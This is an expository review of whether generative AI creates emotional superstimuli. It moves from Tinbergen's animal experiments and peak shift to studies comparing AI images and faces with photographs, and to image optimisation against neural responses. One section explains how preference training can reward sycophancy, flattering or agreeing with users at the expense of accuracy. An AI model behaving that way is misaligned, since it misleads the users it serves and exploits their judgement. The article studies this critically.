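# Emotional superstimuli from generative AI: the evidence and the risk of manipulation

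## What a superstimulus is and what would show that AI makes one

A superstimulus, also called a supernormal stimulus, is an artificial thing that draws a stronger response than the natural thing it imitates. The idea comes from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, and mainly from the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen. He showed painted models to birds and fish to find out which features of a parent, a rival or an egg triggered their behaviour, and some exaggerated models worked better than lifelike ones. Generative AI, software that produces images, music and text after training on large collections of human work, could create superstimuli for people. Developers can use it to produce thousands of pictures or messages and adjust it according to how people respond, so they might arrive at something that moves people more than human work does, or persuades them more easily. Experiments can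 test whether they have, but the animal research shows that such experiments can easily mislead.

### Gulls, sticklebacks and eggs

Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent then brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported how newly hatched chicks responded to a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks pecked more when the bill was long and narrow. They pecked most at a slender red rod, pointed at one end, with three white stripes near the point, even though it hardly looked like a gull.

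Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with a related species. In one test, 31 incubator-hatched chicks pecked at the striped rod an average of 21.7 times in 30 seconds, and at a flat card model of an adult's head 17.1 times. The gap was larger in a second test with 22 chicks (20.9 pecks against 10.4) and much smaller in a third (22.0 against 20.1). The rod and the card head were the same in all three tests, but in the third, most of the other models had three of the rod's four special features. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing a series of such attractive objects made the chicks peck more at everything. The size of a superstimulus effect can therefore depend on what else the subject sees in the same session. Because the head was a card model, these tests also don't show that chicks would peck more at the rod than at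 a real gull.

It is still unclear why the rod works. Ross-Smith added its features to the card head one at a time and found that white stripes alone raised pecking from 10.4 to 17.1, while a longer or thinner bill had almost no effect. Tinbergen and Perdeck had proposed that a crouching chick first sees the bill from below, where it looks thin and red, but a model showing that view got no more pecks than the ordinary side view. Ross-Smith leans towards an inborn preference for striped, wormlike food, but could not rule out an accident of the chick's nervous system.

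In Tinbergen's original data, the chicks pecked more at a model with a black patch than at one with a red patch. He attributed this to a flaw in his method, since he had shown the red model more often than any other and the chicks had presumably tired of it. According to John Whitfield's 2009 news report for *Nature*, reposted on *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, Tinbergen then compared red and black directly, showing each equally often. He found that the chicks pecked more at red, and he used the result to correct the older figures. He disclosed the correction at first but had stopped mentioning it by the time of his books of 1951 and 1953.

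He turned out to be roughly right. In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with replicas of the original models. Red again failed to come first as long as they showed it more often than the rest. When they showed all the models equally often, which Tinbergen never did, red came first and the order of the others stayed the same. Most people who cite the gull chicks are citing a result that nobody had properly obtained until sixty years later, because unequal exposure had hidden it.

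The other standard example is the male three-spined stickleback, a small fish that turns red underneath in spring and drives rivals from its territory. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, placed models in more than 20 territories. Males attacked crude models with red bellies far more intensely than models without red, however lifelike. The experiment compared models with each other, so it shows that redness matters more than shape. It doesn't show that males attack models harder than real rivals, though popular accounts often say so. Tinbergen insisted that experimenters test their best model against the live animal. He added that a strong response to a model proves little by itself, because a highly motivated animal will respond to good and bad models alike.

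Even the effect of red is less dependable than its fame suggests. In *The Effects of Male Nuptial Coloration On Stickleback Aggression* (1982), territorial males tended overall to bite the dummy without red more than the one with it. There is some evidence for an effect of exaggerated size. *Mate choice and the supernormality effect in female sticklebacks (Gasterosteus aculeatus)* (Rowland, 1989) reports that females more readily followed the larger of two dummy males moved to imitate a courtship display.

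Evidence of a superstimulus must show that an animal prefers an artificial object to the natural one, not just that it accepts the object as a substitute. Dewey (2007) recounts the textbook case of a greylag goose, which rolls stray eggs back to its nest and will roll a gigantic artificial egg with more than normal vigour. Ross-Smith lists similar findings for herring gulls and oystercatchers. But Tinbergen also reported that gulls will sit on rounded objects of many sizes, and that blue, yellow, black and white eggs work equally well, though gulls throw red ones out of the nest. These last findings show that gulls accept many substitutes, not that they prefer them to real eggs. Similarly, showing that people respond to a generated poem much as they respond to a human one establishes only that the generated poem is a good substitute.

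### Peak shift

The chicks in these tests had no experience of gulls, so their bias towards the rod was inborn. Learning can produce a similar bias, which psychologists call peak shift.

A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a light of one colour will also peck at similar colours, but less and less as they grow more different from the rewarded one. If the bird is also trained to ignore a second colour that never brings food, it no longer pecks most at the rewarded colour. It pecks most at a colour it never saw in training, one that lies beyond the rewarded colour on the side away from the unrewarded one.

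*Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* sets out the usual explanation for the pigeon case. Reward produces a curve of attraction that peaks at one colour, and non-reward or punishment produces an overlapping curve of inhibition that peaks at the other. The response to any colour is the attraction minus the inhibition. A small step from the rewarded colour, away from the unrewarded one, barely reduces attraction because that curve is flat at its peak, but it does reduce inhibition, which is still falling there. The net response must therefore peak a little past the rewarded colour.

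Peak shift can be modest. In the bumblebee experiments of *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023), the bees visited the shifted stimulus about as often as the trained one, so the peak was flattened but hardly displaced. In people, the effect depends on how they approach the task. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* (2018) notes that peak shift emerges when something hinders people from working out a rule. A person who has consciously worked out how the two stimuli differ can apply that knowledge to new ones, and may respond quite differently from a pigeon.

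Some biologists treat peak shift and supernormal responses as one phenomenon. Ross-Smith prefers a continuum from inborn biases to learned ones. The learned end is probably more relevant to human emotion, since nobody is born with a response to film scores or consoling text messages.

### The extension to people

The psychologist Deirdre Barrett, of Harvard Medical School, applied the idea to humans in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. She argues that human instincts for food, sex and defending territory evolved on the savannah, and that modern societies now surround people with exaggerated versions of what those instincts evolved to seek, a problem called evolutionary mismatch. Junk food and pornography are the usual examples. Writers have since described companion chatbots as supernormal stimuli too.

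The idea of human superstimuli is useful for generating hypotheses, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the gull work, which was itself shaky. An experimenter can hatch a chick in an incubator and count its first pecks, but adults come to any experiment with decades of learning. Their strong response to a sweet snack might reflect an evolved bias, a habit, or good advertising. The natural stimulus is also harder to identify in humans. Researchers can compare a rod with a parent's bill, but it is unclear what the natural counterpart of a television drama would be. Much of the evidence also measures how much people consume, which depends partly on price and ease of access. A product can beat its rivals because it is cheap and always available, even if people respond to it no more strongly, and this explanation fits generative AI well.

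### Measuring a feeling

Psychologists who study emotion commonly describe feelings along two dimensions, valence and arousal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Arousal is how activated or calm the person feels. Terror and elation, for example, are both high in arousal but opposite in valence.

The simplest way to measure either is to ask people, usually on a numbered scale. Unlike most bodily measures, ratings show whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. But they are also affected by anything else that changes how a person fills in a scale, such as the previous item, the answer that seems expected, and the person's opinion of AI.

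Bodily measures are harder to fake, but they mostly track only arousal. Pupils widen when people look at exciting pictures, whether attractive or horrible. They also widen with mental effort and narrow in bright light, so a generated image can seem more arousing than the photograph beside it just because it is darker. Researchers therefore have to match the brightness of the images before comparing responses to them. Skin conductance, which electrodes on the fingers or palm record, rises with tiny increases in sweat, and it can rise with disgust as well as delight. The response lags a second or more behind the event, fades with repetition, and is very small in some people. Neither measure can establish that a work was moving or meaningful, or that anyone would want to see it again.

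A raw difference means little without some idea of how much individuals vary. An effect size therefore divides the difference between two groups by the spread of individual scores. Researchers write the result as *d*, or as *g* when they add a small correction for sample size. In the first of Ross-Smith's gull tests, the rod drew 21.74 pecks and the card head 17.13, a difference of 4.61. The standard errors she reports for 31 chicks imply that individual counts had a spread, or standard deviation, of about 6.3 pecks. Dividing 4.61 by 6.3 gives a *d* of about 0.7.

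By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this superstimulus, from the best-known family of examples in the literature, has a medium-to-large effect. If the counts follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen count for the rod would exceed a randomly chosen count for the card about 70 per cent of the time. The effect-size calculation ignores that the same chicks saw both models. A formula based on each chick's own difference could give another figure, which is one reason to be careful when comparing effect sizes across studies. Studies of persuasion often report percentage points instead, meaning the difference between two percentages or between two positions on a scale from 0 to 100. A five-point shift could be a large effect size if people nearly all agree to begin with, but a small one if their views vary widely.

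### Four questions for every case

To show that AI makes an emotional superstimulus, a study would have to find that people respond more strongly to its output than to good human work of the same kind, and that the difference comes from the work itself. That leads to four questions:

1. Was the human work a fair match?
2. Did people know who, or what, made each piece?
3. Was the outcome liking, feeling, belief or action?
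4. Was the AI output ordinary, or had someone selected it for its effect?

The gull experiments show most of the reasons why it matters what AI output is compared with. A rod that draws a stronger response than a cardboard head may or may not draw a stronger one than a real parent. Likewise, a generated poem that outperforms an amateur's may or may not outperform a good poet's. The things compared also need to match in length, subject and brightness, and in how often people encounter each kind. Tinbergen's first experiment went wrong because it did not equalize exposure.

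Unlike gull chicks tested with cardboard models, people may have opinions about where a stimulus came from. Their opinions about AI can produce a label effect, which is a change in response caused by being told who or what made a work when the work itself is unchanged. An experiment with honest labels therefore measures responses to the work and to its maker's reputation together. Hiding the labels helps separate the two, although participants may still guess the maker, and outside the laboratory people often know, or think they know, who or what made a work.

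Researchers also easily conflate liking, emotion, belief and behavior. A result about one of these outcomes is at best a hint about the others. Someone can like a cheerful tune without feeling much, weep at a film without changing any beliefs, or change an opinion on a questionnaire and still vote the same way.

Tinbergen and Perdeck tested many models, and the striped rod is famous because it drew the strongest response. A researcher who generates many images and keeps the one with the strongest measured response is selecting in the same way. The result shows how strong a stimulus can be made, but it is poor evidence of what a person gets from typing an ordinary request. It is also not a comparison of human and machine ability unless the researcher has put the human works through the same selection.

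### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is a narrower category, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement rather than informing it. A doctor who accurately describes what smoking does to the lungs may frighten a patient into quitting, but this isn't manipulation, because the fear is a reasonable response to the facts. A salesman who invents a deadline so that the customer has no time to think is manipulating, even if the product is good.

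Strong emotion is therefore not enough to show that something is manipulative, since people buy tickets to sad films in order to cry. Success at changing minds is not enough either. A chatbot could do so with accurate and relevant information, with invented statistics or with flattery, and the average change in opinion could be identical. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at what the system wrote and at whether people would still endorse the change once they knew how it came about. The worry about superstimuli is that they could provide a means of manipulation. If some pattern of words or images reliably sets off a response whatever the facts are, whoever controls the pattern can bypass other people's judgement.

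### How training can select for a response

Developers could make an emotional superstimulus without intending to, because of how they train their models. They first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. This makes the model fluent but not especially helpful, so they then use preference training, which adjusts it so that its outputs score higher with human raters, users, or another model that imitates them.

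In the classic version, the model writes two or more answers to the same request and a person picks the best one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score predicting how well people would rate it. The standard formula converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer, which is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when they differ by one point. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some newer methods skip the reward model and learn from the choices directly. Developers can also replace the raters' choices with users' thumbs-up clicks or with engagement, which includes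 measures of use such as replies, time spent or return visits.

The score rewards whatever swayed the people who chose between answers. If they preferred accurate answers, training favours accuracy. If they also had a weakness for warmth, confidence or being told they were right, training favours those too, and can end in sycophancy, which is flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. This loosely resembles peak shift, because a reward model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and training then searches for whatever scores highest, which may lie well outside the range of answers the raters saw. But peak shift describes how pigeons actually behave, while a high score only predicts what people would prefer, and the prediction can be wrong. Readers may find an answer that scores very high gushing, so only a test on people can distinguish an emotional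 superstimulus from a scoring error.

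## Emotional photographs compared with AI-generated images

Psychologists often use photographs to make volunteers feel sad, amused or disgusted in a laboratory. They take these from standard collections such as the International Affective Picture System (IAPS), which lists how strongly earlier viewers responded to each picture. These ratings make the collections a convenient benchmark for AI-generated images. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Generate Affective Images*, Behnke, Kłoskowski and colleagues (2026) used these collections to build a library of 847 generated images for 12 emotional states, and tested it in six studies with 2,470 people from 58 countries. Only the first study, with 589 people, compared AI images with photographs. The other five compared AI images with each other or collected ratings of them.

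### Making the library

The team picked 284 photographs that had drawn strong reactions in earlier research, and 78 neutral ones. They asked the language model ChatGPT 4o to describe each photograph, then gave the description to an image generator, usually Midjourney or Freepik, to make a new picture of the same kind of scene. Many pictures had faults, especially in hands and faces, so the team marked the faulty areas and had the generator redo them. They made 310 images this way and another 136 from their own ideas. From all of these, they chose 20 for each emotional state, judging quality and fit by eye.

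Most of the source photographs showed European or North American settings, so the team had ChatGPT rewrite some of the descriptions for African, Asian and Latin American settings, and later for India and Arabic-speaking countries. Researchers from those regions checked the resulting images, and the team corrected 81 in the first round and 45 of 120 in the second. Some reviewers objected that pictures of Africa focused too much on poverty, or that traditional clothes and flowers looked forced. The team also made versions that changed the sex or age of the people shown.

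Each participant saw 12 photographs and 12 AI images in random order, for four seconds each. After each picture, they rated how strongly they felt each of the 12 states, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). They also rated valence, arousal and the urge to approach or avoid. The invitation described the project as a new image library for eliciting emotion, and the team explained the project's full purpose at the end.

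### Results by emotion

On the seven-point scale, people rated the intended emotion at an average of 4.75 for AI images and 4.67 for photographs, an effect size of 0.03. AI images scored higher for some emotional states and photographs for others. The table gives the results of Behnke and colleagues for each state, in points on the same scale. Nurturant love is roughly the tenderness people feel towards a baby, and attachment love the warmth they feel towards someone they rely on.

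| Intended state | AI images | Photographs | Difference | *d* | Smallest noticeable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 5.08 | 4.53 | +0.55 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Awe | 4.97 | 4.59 | +0.38 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Nurturant love | 4.70 | 4.39 | +0.31 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Craving | 5.38 | 5.13 | +0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Joy | 4.78 | 4.55 | +0.23 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| Attachment love | 3.73 | 3.52 | +0.21 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
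| Fear | 4.76 | 4.66 | +0.10 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Neutral | 4.63 | 4.61 | +0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Excitement | 4.12 | 4.14 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.28 |
| Sadness | 4.96 | 5.17 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| Anger | 4.80 | 5.06 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.41 |
| Disgust | 5.10 | 5.39 | −0.28 | −0.14 | 0.45 |

AI images had their largest advantage over photographs in amusement, but it was small. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of an amusing AI image would be higher than one of an amusing photograph about 58 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the gull chicks' responses to the striped rod compared with the cardboard head was about 70 per cent.

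The amusement result is also the least reliable of the large ones. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 0.93 points, which is wide for a study with 589 people, probably because very few of the pictures were meant to amuse. An interval that wide implies about 200 ratings for each kind of image. Each picture received about 74 ratings, so the result probably comes from about three pairs of pictures, and three different pairs might have given a different result. The same calculation gives about a dozen pairs for awe, which makes that result more trustworthy.

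In the main statistical model, which accounted for some pictures working better than others of the same kind, AI images and photographs did not clearly differ overall in how strongly they evoked the intended emotion (interval −0.17 to 0.28 points). Only arousal was clearly higher for AI images, by 0.12 points, and neither kind of picture was very arousing, with averages just above 2 out of 7.

The team's choice of photographs may have slightly favoured the AI images. They picked photographs that earlier viewers had scored highly, and some of those scores must have been partly luck, so the same photographs would tend to score a bit lower with new viewers. The generated versions had no earlier scores, so this effect didn't apply to them. But nobody had tuned them to a measured response, so they don't show how strong a deliberately optimised image could be.

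### Differences people can notice

With enough ratings, researchers can detect differences too small for anyone to feel. Behnke and colleagues therefore estimated the smallest difference that people notice. After the ratings, participants saw matched pictures side by side and judged whether one had made them feel an emotion much less, slightly less, equally, slightly more or much more than the other. When participants called a pair slightly different, their earlier ratings of the two pictures differed by about a third of a point on average.

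As effect sizes, these noticeable differences range from 0.05 to 0.29. They have a different denominator from the *d* values in the table, so comparing the two in raw points is safer. The team divided the noticeable differences by the spread of the gaps between paired ratings, and the main results by the spread of the ratings themselves.

In raw points, only the differences for amusement and awe clearly exceed the threshold, while those for the two kinds of love are right at it. The shortfalls for sadness, anger and disgust are well below it. An average person would therefore probably not notice that the AI images were less saddening, but might notice that they were funnier.

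The published threshold of 0.42 points is imprecise because it averages two very different results. People who called the AI image slightly more amusing had earlier rated it 0.76 points higher, but people who called it slightly less amusing had rated it only 0.08 points lower. Behnke and colleagues present their estimates as rough benchmarks rather than cut-offs. In the side-by-side comparison, the most common answer on every measure was that the two pictures felt the same.

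Cultural tailoring made even less difference. In two studies with 1,001 people in total, images adapted to the viewer's own region scored 4.70 for the intended emotion, compared with 4.61 for images adapted to other regions. This gap of 0.09 points (*d* = 0.05) is less than a third of the smallest difference people notice. Attachment love gained the most, at 0.22 points, which is just above the smallest noticeable difference for that emotion. Changing the sex or age of the people shown had no clear overall effect.

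These adjustments were coarse, since a whole continent often shared one version. *AI can generate images that are just as effective* (Dolan, 2026) quotes Behnke's hope that AI will eventually tailor pictures to each person, so that experiments can induce emotions more reliably. The same technique would interest advertisers. Behnke's notes published with the images, *Library of AI‑Generated Affective Images (LAI‑GAI)*, list targeted persuasion, behavioural manipulation and advertising optimisation among the unsuitable uses. But nothing in the regional results suggests that personal tailoring would have a large effect, and the team has not tested it.

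### Why the negative images fell short

The generators' safety filters probably explain much of the shortfall in anger and disgust. Behnke and colleagues could not get some generators to show serious injuries, and in the early stages the filters also blocked milder scenes such as street fights and cruelty to animals. The AI versions were therefore often tamer than the photographs they were meant to match. Companies choose these limits, and some are less strict than others. The team found that Seedream would make realistic disgusting pictures that Midjourney and Google's Imagen restricted.

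The sixth study used newer, less restrictive models, and their disgusting pictures of adults averaged 5.72, compared with 5.39 for the photographs in the first study. Different people rated different scenes in the two studies, so this is only weak evidence that AI-generated images may no longer fall short of photographs.

Chiu, Sou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond traditional stimuli*, also produced effective unpleasant images. They generated 200 pictures, half neutral and half showing things like car accidents and animals trapped under trees. Young adults in Hong Kong rated them on nine-point scales. The negative pictures had average valence ratings between 2.5 and 2.7, where 1 is very negative, which is close to published figures for photographs.

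Published figures are a weak comparison, though, because people's ratings depend on what else they see in the session. Some of the supposedly neutral images scored as high as 7.8 for valence, and Chiu and colleagues suspect that they looked pleasant next to so many disasters. Ross-Smith found a similar effect of context in gull chicks when attractive models surrounded the rod. Chiu and colleagues also accepted pictures that looked artificial, and 30 participants across their two studies remarked that the pictures were AI-generated.

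### Sharper, newer and better-looking

Some photographs in the standard collections date from the 1980s and 1990s. They can be blurry, and a dated hairstyle can make a frightening scene faintly comic. Behnke and colleagues built their library of AI images partly to avoid these problems, so the images had an advantage that has little to do with AI. A new photograph of the same scene, taken with a good camera, might have done just as well. The first study included no such photographs, so it cannot separate the effect of AI generation from the effect of a recent, sharp picture.

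The team also reports that every face in the AI images was highly attractive and that they had trouble generating any that weren't. This could easily have raised the ratings for joy or love. It cannot explain the results for awe or craving, because those images showed no people. It probably explains little of the amusement result either, since the team had to create new amusing images with people in them to vary the sex of the person shown.

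For awe, the most likely explanations are picture quality and how well the generators produce spectacular scenery. Behnke and colleagues noticed that Midjourney was especially consistent at producing awe-inspiring scenes. If a generator exaggerates the features that make a landscape impressive, that would be a mild version of what Tinbergen did with the gull's bill. But calendar photographers also exaggerate these features, and the study did not include their work.

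### Responses in the brain and the eyes

Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, removed some of these differences. At the University of Florida, they showed 109 people, mostly students, photographs from IAPS and similar sources along with an AI version of each. Within each of two rounds, all the pictures had the same pixel dimensions and matched brightness. They did not tell participants where the pictures came from.

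The researchers recorded ratings, pupil size and electrical activity at the scalp. One of their main measures was the late positive potential, a brain response that appears roughly 400 to 800 milliseconds after a picture and is normally larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size for this difference was 0.74 for photographs and 0.52 for AI images in the first round, and 0.79 and 0.63 in the second. In the first round, pupil size showed almost no such difference for AI images. In the second, the effect size for pupils was 0.76 for photographs and 0.59 for AI images.

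People's ratings separated pleasant, neutral and unpleasant pictures about equally well for photographs and AI images, but their bodily responses differed less between emotional and neutral pictures when the pictures were AI-generated.

The gap in brain response between emotional and neutral pictures was smaller for AI images partly because neutral AI images produced a larger response than neutral photographs. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that neutral AI images may be more engaging. They might also just look slightly odd, since a chair with misshapen legs can hold attention without stirring emotion. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Stable Cascade, which are now old, so the weaker results may not apply to current models. Still, this is the more tightly controlled comparison, and it shows no sign of a superstimulus.

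Three of the same researchers also worked on *Neural Responses to Natural Versus AI-generated Affective Images* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) to track changes in blood flow inside the brain. The paper presented preliminary results from 28 people who viewed 60 IAPS photographs and 60 matching AI images. Both kinds of image activated higher visual areas and the insula, a region involved in emotion. The team then trained a program to tell from activity in the visual cortex whether a person was looking at a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant photograph. The program also worked on responses to AI images, and one trained on responses to AI images worked for photographs.

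This shows that the two kinds of picture produce similar patterns of brain activity, but not which produces the stronger emotion, because a pattern can stay the same while the activity gets stronger or weaker. The visual areas involved also respond to simple properties such as shapes and edges, which a matched image would share with its original.

### Faces that look trustworthy

AI images have outperformed real ones most often when they show faces. In the best-known early study, from 2022, Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid tested faces from StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, one program generates images and another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves in response to the other. Scientific American reported that participants correctly identified faces as real or synthetic 48.2 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and rated the synthetic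 faces slightly more trustworthy, at 4.82 against 4.48 out of 7. In 2023 Miller and colleagues found that people judged White AI faces to be human more often than real White faces. According to the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*, this did not hold for faces of people of colour, and the researchers attributed this to training data dominated by White faces.

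People trust faces from newer image generators more than those from older ones, but don't find them more realistic. Most generators now use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* describes experiments by Alexis McGuire and colleagues that included both diffusion faces and faces from older GAN generators. People rated real faces at 4.03 for trustworthiness, GAN faces at 4.36 and diffusion faces at 4.70. A separate group correctly identified faces as real or synthetic 58.4 per cent of the time. That group found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces, so greater realism doesn't explain why people trusted the diffusion faces more.

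One popular explanation is that AI faces are more average, since average faces tend to seem familiar. Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, tested this on the 1,200 faces from which McGuire's team had drawn. They located 478 points on each face and measured how far it was from the average real face of the same gender and race. AI faces were slightly closer to the average, but averageness was unrelated to whether people recognised a face as real or synthetic. It was associated with higher trust in only 10 of the 24 combinations of source, gender and race. GAN and diffusion faces were also about equally average, so averageness cannot explain why people trusted the diffusion faces more.

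The trust gap may partly reflect the difference between snapshots and professional pictures. The real faces came from Flickr, while the diffusion faces came from Adobe Firefly, which was trained partly on Adobe's stock photographs. People in stock photographs are often smiling and well lit. Ivory and Nightingale note that happy expressions raise trust and that they did not measure how happy the faces looked. Until someone compares AI faces with real stock portraits, this explanation can't be ruled out.

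Attractiveness shows the largest difference. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026), in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, generated a face to match each of 32 real ones in age, colouring and structure. They turned all the pictures grey and cropped them to an oval without hair. The 54 participants still rated the AI faces more attractive, at 4.58 against 3.55 out of 7. This gap of about one point is nearly twice the largest gap for any emotion in the picture library. The reported *d* of 1.31 is not comparable with those of Behnke and colleagues, because averaging each person's ratings over 16 faces of each kind removes much of the noise.

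The real faces came from a research database of people who were not chosen for their looks. Two thirds of participants mentioned skin texture or blemishes as a clue to which faces were artificial, so smooth skin may explain much of the gap. Comparing the artificial faces with retouched photographs of professional models would have been a harder test.

Sulimani and colleagues also tested memory, and people recognised AI faces 72.9 per cent of the time and real ones 66.6 per cent. The difference seems to reflect a bias towards choosing AI faces rather than better memory for them. When both faces on the screen were real, people picked the one they had seen 74.8 per cent of the time, compared with 65.5 per cent when both were AI-generated. AI faces did better only in mixed pairs, where people were right 79.8 per cent of the time if they had seen the AI face before and 58.2 per cent if they had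 seen the real one. They therefore chose the AI face in about 61 per cent of mixed pairs, although it was the right answer in only half. AI faces may feel familiar, which fits the idea that they are more typical and less distinctive.

It is still unclear how often people can spot AI-generated images. Participants in this study were right about 65 per cent of the time, whereas Hareli and David (2026), in *Creating and validating photorealistic AI-generated facial expression stimuli for emotion research*, made expressive faces that people could not reliably tell from photographs. The qualities that researchers want to measure also affect people's judgements of whether an image is real. Dolan (2025), in *Attractiveness shapes beliefs about whether faces are real or AI-generated, study finds*, describes an experiment in which every face was real, yet participants called many of them fake, influenced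 by how attractive and trustworthy they looked.

*Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance Between Real and AI‐Generated Orthodontic Treatment* comes closer to isolating what AI adds to a face. Participants found AI-generated results of orthodontic treatment more attractive than real ones. The researchers suggest that the generator improved symmetry and smoothness, and note that it was not constrained by bone and gums. This is close to the classic idea of a superstimulus, although the study measured attractiveness, not emotion.

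In the other comparison, *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 American adults judged headshots that were either professional photographs or AI-generated images of the same people. The AI images still had an advantage over professional work, but the advantage was in rated picture quality. Telling people that a picture was AI-generated lowered their rating of it.

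## Images optimised against a measured response

Some researchers have used measured responses to choose the next images. This is the closest modern equivalent of Tinbergen's method, except that a generator can produce thousands of variants, while he had to make his models by hand. Behnke and colleagues, by contrast, chose their images by eye and never adjusted them to make viewers feel more.

The method is a loop:

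1. A generator makes a batch of images.
2. The researchers measure how strongly a viewer responds to each one, or have a program predict the response from earlier data.
3. They keep the strongest images, or change the generator's input in whatever direction raised the response.
4. They make a new batch from the result and start again.

The loop works because these generators build each picture from a list of numbers, called a code. Small changes to the code usually make small changes to the picture, so a program can improve an image step by step. Predicting responses is much quicker and easier than measuring real ones, and the measurements are noisy. But a loop that relies on predictions can end up with images that don't produce the predicted response.

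### Images evolved for single neurons

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran the loop on live monkeys. They recorded from the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system where many cells respond to complex things such as faces and hands. Each run began with 40 images of random grey texture. The monkey saw each image for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded the electrical pulses, or spikes, from one neuron or a small cluster. The codes for the ten images that drew the most spikes went into the next generation unchanged, along with 30 new codes that the program made by mixing and randomly altering successful ones. A run lasted one to three hours and up to 250 generations, depending on how long the monkey would keep looking at the screen.

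The team ran 46 of these experiments in six monkeys. Responses to the evolved images changed significantly in 45 of them, and the change was almost always an increase. The team then compared the strongest response to any evolved image with the strongest response to any natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the response to the evolved image was stronger in 24 of those.

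These experiments could have repeated Tinbergen's mistake with the red patch, because the natural images were shown repeatedly while most of the evolved ones were new. Neurons, like chicks, respond less to familiar stimuli. Ponce and colleagues checked for this and found that, depending on the animal, the average response to natural images changed by between −11 and +9 spikes per second over a run, while the response to evolved images rose by 25 to 84. Familiarity therefore explains little of the rise.

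The highest of thousands of noisy measurements is also partly due to luck, but when the team retested one neuron two days later, images from later generations still drew stronger responses than images from earlier ones. The later images showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish patch with dark spots. The team also tested the neuron with 2,550 natural images, and five of the ten that drew the strongest responses showed a monkey's head and torso. The evolved image resembles a monkey only loosely, as Tinbergen's striped rod does a gull.

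This is good evidence of a superstimulus for a neuron, but the image that most excites a neuron may have little to do with what the animal perceives. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a single cell that responds strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

### Images tuned for memory

*GANalyze* (Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues, 2019) used a predictor, MemNet, to make images more memorable. MemNet came from an online study of how easily people remembered 60,000 images, according to MIT News' *What makes an image memorable*. The team looked for a single direction, θ, in which to move any image's code, *z*, so that MemNet's score would rise by a chosen amount, α. The new code is *z* + αθ, and a negative α makes the image less memorable.

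They made five versions of each of 1,500 generated images, with α running from −0.2 to 0.2, and tested them in an online memory game. Players watched a stream of 215 images, each shown for 0.6 seconds, and pressed a key whenever an image repeated. Each increase in α raised the share of repeats that players caught. The team estimated that a player with a 50 per cent chance of recognising the original image would recognise the most memorable version about 59 per cent of the time and the least memorable about 41 per cent.

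The more memorable versions tended to have a larger, rounder and more central subject, brighter colours and less clutter. Enlarging the subject alone had a much weaker effect, so size does not explain the whole difference. But the players saw only generated images, so the experiment cannot show whether any of them were more memorable than a striking photograph.

Goetschalckx and colleagues also built a version for valence, which made skies bluer and gave one teddy bear what looked like a bigger smile. They tested those images only with their own valence predictor, not with people.

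### Images designed for the human brain

Researchers rarely have electrodes inside a healthy person's brain, and fMRI is too slow and awkward for adjusting images during a scan. Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023), in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, therefore optimised the images in advance. They used scans of eight people, who had each viewed at least 9,000 photographs, to predict the responses of three visual regions, which specialise in faces, bodies and written words. For each region, they generated 40 images to maximise the predicted response. They also picked from 72,000 photographs the 40 with the highest predicted responses.

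Six new people then viewed the images in a scanner. Images designed for a strong response drew stronger responses than images designed for an average one, and the gap was larger where the predictor was more accurate. But the generated images did not draw stronger responses than the best photographs in any of the three target regions. The face and body regions showed no significant difference, and the word region responded more to photographs, possibly because the generator could not produce readable text. Among neighbouring regions, one face area and one body area responded more to the generated images, while another face area and another word area responded more to the photographs.

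In a second session, the team tailored images to each person's face region. The targeted region did not clearly respond more to images generated for that person than to ones generated for somebody else, but three other face areas did. Gains over natural images were small and confined to a few areas. The face area that had responded more to generated images in the first session did so again, by 0.10 on a normalised scale, while another responded more to photographs, by 0.08.

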